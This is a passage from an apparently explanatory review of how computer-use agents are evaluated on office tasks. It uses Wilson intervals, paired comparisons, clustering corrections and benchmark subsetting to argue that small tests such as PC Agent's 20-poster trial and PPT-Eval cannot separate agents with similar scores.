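*OSWorld 2.0* argues that high scores on short tasks overstate progress. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of tasks on the repaired version of the original OSWorld but only 20.6% on the new benchmark. This is a sound warning about what short tests leave out, but the short-task results still hold, and many office requests are as small as duplicating two slides.

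Later evidence on ordinary office software counts against a more fundamental objection from Steelman Labs, that agents do badly because they can't operate interfaces as people do. Steelman Labs argues that agents use code to avoid clicking, and that larger models and more computation are a "dead end". But when Artificial Analysis blocked the usual ways around the interface, five models lost no points to clicking, typing or saving. Newer models also succeeded more often on OSWorld 2.0, though this is weaker evidence that they operate interfaces better, because agents can bypass the interface there.

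Steelman Labs has a stronger case for software that changes while the agent is deciding what to do. It cites WebGames, a set of simple browser challenges that require the reactions and motor control of an average web user. People succeed more than 95% of the time, and models were far behind. A spreadsheet stays still while an agent studies a screenshot, so a perfect score in Excel is weak evidence that the agent can handle an advertisement that drifts across a booking page. The company proposes that a separate, faster system handle the mouse while a larger model plans, and it has published a demonstration of its own model controlling a live interface. A demonstration can't show how reliable the approach is, but comparing it on WebGames with the agents that now do so well in Office would be a natural test.

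## What can a small evaluation establish?

*PC Agent* shows several finished decks as evidence that its agent can make presentations. It also reports a test in which the agent was asked for a batch of 20 posters about Turing Award winners, and 11 met the requirements. The paper calls these experiments preliminary and small in scale, and says that testing how well the approach generalises would take large-scale experiments across many programs and kinds of work. But elsewhere it calls the agent's performance outstanding and says that its decks "substantially surpass existing solutions".

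### Eleven posters out of 20

The posters show that this system could do such work in 2024. One good poster made without help would establish that, and 11 are very unlikely to be a fluke.

Neither the posters nor the decks give a reliable success rate. For the decks, even the number of attempts is unknown. An agent that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of producing at least one good deck in 20 attempts, so a good example is compatible with a very low success rate.

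The poster test at least has a known number of attempts. A standard way to express its uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which for an observed rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ attempts runs between

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a 95% interval, $z$ is 1.96. With $\hat{p}=0.55$ and $n=20$, the interval runs from 34% to 74%. The result is therefore consistent with an agent that completes about one poster in three or one that completes nearly three in four. Narrowing the interval to within five percentage points either side would take about 380 posters.

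Even this wide interval understates the uncertainty, because it is calculated as if the 20 posters were independent attempts. They were all made from the same template in a single batch. If that template happened to suit the agent, all 20 posters benefited, so the interval applies at most to posters made from this template.

The count of 11 also depends on how strict the judges were. In some of the nine failures, the agent finished a poster that deviated subtly from what the designers wanted. If more lenient judges had accepted three of those posters, the success rate would have been 70%. The paper doesn't give the number of judges, their instructions or how often they agreed.

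*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports human judgment more fully. Users submitted tasks, watched two unnamed agents attempt each one and voted for the better attempt. The researchers kept 2,201 votes and calculated an interval for each agent's rating. They also had three people label the same 100 attempts, and report agreement of 0.78 on correctness and 0.72 on preference, where 1 is perfect agreement. A study of 20 posters doesn't need thousands of votes, but two people could have judged all 20 separately in an afternoon.

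The success rate on 20 posters is a poor guide to the success rate on decks. If the agent is equally reliable at every step and a single mistake ruins the work, a 55% success rate on posters of about 20 steps means it gets each step right about 97% of the time. It would then succeed on about 22% of 50-step decks. The same calculation from the ends of the Wilson interval for the poster rate gives 7% and 47%. Real mistakes don't follow this formula closely, so these figures only illustrate the uncertainty.

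### Better than what?

The claim that PC Agent surpassed existing solutions rests on an example deck that PC Agent made. The paper includes no results for another system on the same assignments. If another system had attempted the same 20 posters, it would have had to complete four or fewer for the difference to be statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, at the 5% level).

The paper also weakens its main claim, that a model can learn complex work from only 133 recordings, by not reporting how the model performed before it was trained on them. The designers trained Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct, a general model with downloadable weights, on the recordings for about two hours. The original model would probably have done much worse, but without its results nobody can work out how many of the 11 posters the recordings account for.

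The recordings also closely resemble the test. In 75 of them, people made presentations to a given specification, switching between PowerPoint and Chrome to collect material, and the test decks required the same routine. Even the agent's adequate web browsing is weak evidence of transfer to other work, because both groups of recordings included some use of Chrome. A program that appears in none of the recordings would be a much better test of transfer.

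### Three points apart on 120 tasks

PPT-Eval has six times as many items as the poster test, but it still can't separate agents with similar scores. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 45% of the PPT-Eval tasks through the interface, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 42%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. On this view, an agent has a true success rate on the larger set, and its score is an estimate of that rate. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically strays, is

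$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

A score of 45% on 120 tasks has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The squared errors of two separately measured scores add, so the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 6.4 points. Gandhi and colleagues averaged three runs per model, and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about two points. Accounting for this lowers the standard error of the difference to about 6.0 points, so the 95% interval for Opus's three-point lead runs from about −9 to +15 points.

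Opus had a larger lead on the 30 hard tasks, 35% to 17%. That gap is at most about two standard errors, and it is the largest of three differences a reader could have singled out. Sonnet led by four points on the medium tasks.

The benchmark can establish large differences. People completed 80% of the tasks, 35 percentage points more than Opus, a gap of about six standard errors.

A paired comparison can be more precise. Instead of comparing two averages, it compares the agents task by task, so a task that both find easy or both find impossible contributes no noise. If $s_{A,i}$ and $s_{B,i}$ are the two agents' scores on task $i$, and $d_i = s_{A,i}-s_{B,i}$, the standard error comes from the spread of these differences:

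$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(d_i-\bar{d}\right)^2}$$

The gain depends on how strongly the two sets of scores correlate. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce PPT-Eval's 6.0 points to about 4.2.

Pairing the results by task would probably not turn a lead as small as Opus's into strong evidence. Suppose each agent ran once, and Opus completed four more tasks than Sonnet. In the case most favourable to Opus, the agents' results would differ on only four tasks, all of which Opus completed and Sonnet did not. Even this would be weak evidence, because four fair coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight.

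A paired comparison requires each agent's result on every task, and many papers don't report these results. A Stanford University site lists 1,835 of them as publicly released for *OSWorld 2.0*, covering 108 tasks and eight systems. Researchers can use them for paired comparisons without running the agents again.

Miller also gives a formula for deciding in advance how many tasks a test needs. Under his example's assumptions, detecting a true difference of three points 80% of the time takes about 969 questions. Under similar assumptions, a test like PPT-Eval, with 120 tasks and three runs per agent, can reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more.

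### Ten tasks to a deck

These calculations assume that tasks are independent, but PPT-Eval's 120 tasks come from only 12 decks. An agent that misreads one deck's unusual layout might fail several of that deck's ten tasks for the same reason. Another task on the same deck would then add less information than a task on a new deck.

Survey researchers measure this loss with the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of tasks per deck and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on the same deck. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and PPT-Eval's 120 tasks are about as informative as 63 independent tasks.

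The value of 0.1 is an assumption. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the correlation on two other benchmarks. Coding tasks from the same software project had a median correlation of only 0.034. For school maths problems made by changing the names and numbers in a template, it was 0.74. These values would have very different effects on PPT-Eval:

| Correlation within a deck | Where the value comes from | Equivalent independent tasks | Standard error of the difference |
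|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully independent tasks | 120 | 6.0 points |
| 0.034 | Coding tasks from one project | 92 | 6.8 points |
| 0.1 | Assumption | 63 | 8.2 points |
| 0.74 | Variants of one maths problem | 16 | 16.5 points |

PPT-Eval is probably closer to the coding benchmark, because centring a title and sorting a table are different jobs even in the same deck. Two variants of a maths problem need the same reasoning. PC Agent's posters are more like those variants, since only the person changed from one poster to the next.

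Researchers can correct for clustering after a test, but the usual corrections work badly with few clusters. One of Qiu's experiments used ten maths templates with ten problems each, much like PPT-Eval's arrangement. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, a standard correction, raised this to 85%. Intervals did better when Qiu widened them using a correlation estimated from other questions.

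When 40 coding tasks all came from one project, resampling projects never gave an interval that contained the true score. Results from a single source can't show how much sources differ. The poster test used only one template, so no statistical method could use its results to estimate how PC Agent would do on a second one.

Miller uses an invented example to show how much these corrections can change a conclusion. A model called Dreadnought beats one called Galleon on two of three benchmarks, by about three points each time. After pairing the results and adjusting for clusters, only Galleon's 2.5-point win on the third benchmark, which has 5,000 questions, can be distinguished from noise.

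### Running the same tasks again

An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail it on the next, so researchers often repeat a test and average the results. Averaging reduces the noise from run to run, but not the error that comes from having few tasks.

Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 OSWorld tasks. It scored 87.6% once and 91.6% the other four times, for a mean of 90.8% and a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The error from having only 50 tasks is about 4 points by the usual formula, more than twice the standard deviation between runs. That estimate is only a rough guide, because the researchers didn't choose the tasks at random.

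Astra's scores on 48 of the 50 tasks were the same in all five runs. One run had a lower overall score because Astra failed the other two tasks in it. Six tasks never received full credit. Averaging all five runs would lower the total error from about 4.1 points to 3.8, at five times the cost of a single run. Spending the same money on 250 different tasks would lower it to about 1.8.

Repeating tasks helps more when an agent's results vary more between runs. On PPT-Eval, the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, had a standard deviation of six points between runs, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.5. Miller works through an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from zero to one across questions. In this case, running each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two-thirds.

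### When two tasks decide the order

A few tasks can also have too much influence on a ranking, as the two line-following tasks do among the top four models in Artificial Analysis's office test. Each of the 52 tasks is worth about 1.9 points, so dropping these two, or adding a third like them, could change the order of those four models. Nothing is wrong with the two tasks, but someone choosing an assistant for spreadsheets would learn little from a ranking that depends on line-following. Researchers can detect this dependence by recalculating the ranking, leaving out one task, or one type of task, at a time.

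The usual formula also works poorly for scores close to 100%, like those of the leaders in that test. At a success rate of 100%, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the agent could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this happens in practice, including on a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples. The Wilson interval is much more sensible here. For an agent that completes 50 tasks out of 50, it runs from 93% to 100%.

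Bowyer and colleagues tested methods for calculating confidence intervals on simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, where they knew the true success rates. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and then updates on the results. When questions came in clusters, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave accurate intervals at every size they tried.

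Miller prefers the usual formula, so the two papers disagree about method. The choice hardly matters for PPT-Eval, where both methods give an interval of about 36% to 54% for Opus's 45% score. It does matter for a 20-poster test or for scores close to 100%.

A larger sample doesn't correct for choosing the wrong kind of task. In *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang and colleagues divided 1,000 user tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's, then recalculated the ratings for each group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed in first place, but several other models changed places, and UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the tasks that resembled OSWorld. Adding thousands of OSWorld-like tasks would have made the ratings for that group more precise, but it wouldn't have shown how the models ranked on the other tasks.

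### The case for small tests

Testing agents is expensive. One pass through PPT-Eval with Claude Opus 4.5 costs about $54 and takes three to four hours. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, running GPT-5.4 on CUA-World-Long, a benchmark of long tasks, costs about $4,000. The labor of writing the tasks can cost even more. PPT-Eval's rubrics took an hour and a quarter each to write, and at that rate, rubrics for the 969 tasks in Miller's example would take about 1,200 hours.

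A small test also lets researchers read every attempt closely. PC Agent reports that its agent rarely recovered from mistakes and had particular trouble with dragging. It has no failure rates to support either observation, but much larger studies in 2026 found the same weaknesses in newer agents. Reading a few failures can reveal a problem that an average over 1,000 tasks would hide, though measuring how common the problem is takes more data.

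Small tests are also good for disproving strong claims. If a company advertised an agent that completes 95% of posters, a result of 11 out of 20 would be enough to reject the claim, because an agent that good would complete 11 or fewer less than once in a million tests.

A test can sometimes be shortened without losing much information. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) shows that 100 carefully chosen questions are enough to estimate a language model's score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, with an average error below two points. This works because models tend to succeed and fail on the same groups of questions, so one question can stand in for others. The method can fail for a model that specialises in one subject, because its pattern of successes may differ from those of the models used to choose the questions. PC Agent is such a model, since it was trained mostly to make presentations.

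### Choosing 50 tasks out of 295

Aggarwal and colleagues applied a similar idea to OSWorld. They first removed tasks that depend on live websites, keeping a task only if three reviewers all agreed that it didn't. This left 295 of the 369. They then looked for a small set of tasks on which agents would score and rank much as they do on all 295:

1. They took the results of nine agents on every task. Each task became a list of 18 numbers, made up of each agent's partial score and whether it completed the task in full.
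2. They measured the distance between every pair of tasks. Two tasks are close if the same agents did well on both.
3. They started with 100 different sets of the required size. In each set, they kept swapping a chosen task for an unchosen one as long as this made the set more representative.
4. They kept the most representative set.

The measure of representativeness is called the energy distance. Let $a$ be the average distance from a chosen task to a task in the full benchmark, $b$ the average distance between two chosen tasks, and $c$ the average distance between two tasks in the full benchmark. All three averages count a task's distance to itself as zero. Apart from a constant scaling factor, the energy distance is

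$$2a-b-c$$

A lower score is better. The term $a$ is small when the chosen tasks are close to the benchmark as a whole. The term $b$ is large when those tasks differ from one another, so subtracting it discourages near-duplicates. The term $c$ is the same for every set.

To decide how many tasks to keep, the researchers left out one agent at a time, chose a set of tasks using the others, and scored the missing agent on that set. They then ranked the agents by these scores and by their scores on the full benchmark. They looked for the smallest set size at which the two rankings had a correlation of at least 0.95, and required the sizes one above and one below to pass as well. For OSWorld, that size was 50 tasks, with a correlation of 0.983. With nine agents and assuming no ties, this means that one neighbouring pair swapped places. The 50 tasks take about 15% of the time that all 295 do.

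The estimates of individual scores are less impressive. They were off by an average of 2.2 points with 50 tasks, but by 4.4 points with 49 and 4.2 with 51. The low error at 50 is probably luck, so 4 points is a safer expectation. Picking 50 tasks at random from different difficulty levels gave an error of 4.0 points.

The nine agents also ranged from a small Qwen model to Claude Sonnet 5, and preserving the order of agents that are far apart is much easier than separating the leaders. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which tie for the top score on the 50 tasks, weren't among the agents used to choose those tasks. The researchers acknowledge that the task set may need checking again as agents improve.

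For OSWorld 2.0, the same method kept 52 of the 63 tasks available for selection, close to the 50 it kept for OSWorld. The precision of a score depends mainly on the number of tasks rather than the share kept, so a smaller benchmark can't be cut by as large a share without losing precision.

Two other features probably raised the number. First, the agents completed few OSWorld 2.0 tasks in full, so the gap between two agents could depend on one or two tasks, and removing those could reverse their order. Second, OSWorld 2.0 had results from only seven agents, which made the correlation rule stricter in practice. With seven agents, two separate swaps between neighbours in the ranking push the correlation below 0.95, while with nine agents, three such swaps are allowed. Neither feature guarantees a large set, since a benchmark called CUA-World also had seven agents and needed only 26 of its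 143 tasks, though its rule was based on partial scores alone.

This depends on someone having run the full benchmark first. The 50 tasks are informative because nine agents attempted the full set of 295 from which they were chosen. PC Agent had no larger set of deck tasks to choose from, so its 20 posters on one template couldn't represent a broader set.

### What a small study should report

Miller suggests printing the number of questions and the standard error beside every score, along with the number of clusters if there are any. For two models, he adds the difference, its interval and the correlation between their scores. A small test of office agents needs somewhat more:

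- The number of attempts, including those behind any showcase example. "11 of 20" is better than "55%", because readers can calculate the interval themselves.
- A Wilson or Bayesian interval. The usual formula is acceptable for hundreds of tasks and middling scores.
- The number of different decks or templates.
- The result of every task for every agent, so that others can make paired comparisons and find out whether a few tasks decide the outcome.
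- The number of runs and the spread between them, reported separately from the error due to having few tasks.
- How many people judged the work, whether they knew which agent had made it, and how often they agreed.
- Any overlap between the test and the agent's training, and the score of the same model before training.
- When the researchers chose the tasks. A set fixed in advance is more convincing than one assembled after seeing what the agent does well.

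Most of this takes little extra work. PC Agent could have tested two posters from each of ten templates instead of 20 from one, and given the same assignments to the untrained Qwen model. The interval would still have been wide, but the results would have covered more than one design. If the untrained model had completed only two or three posters, that would have been evidence that the 133 recordings made a difference.
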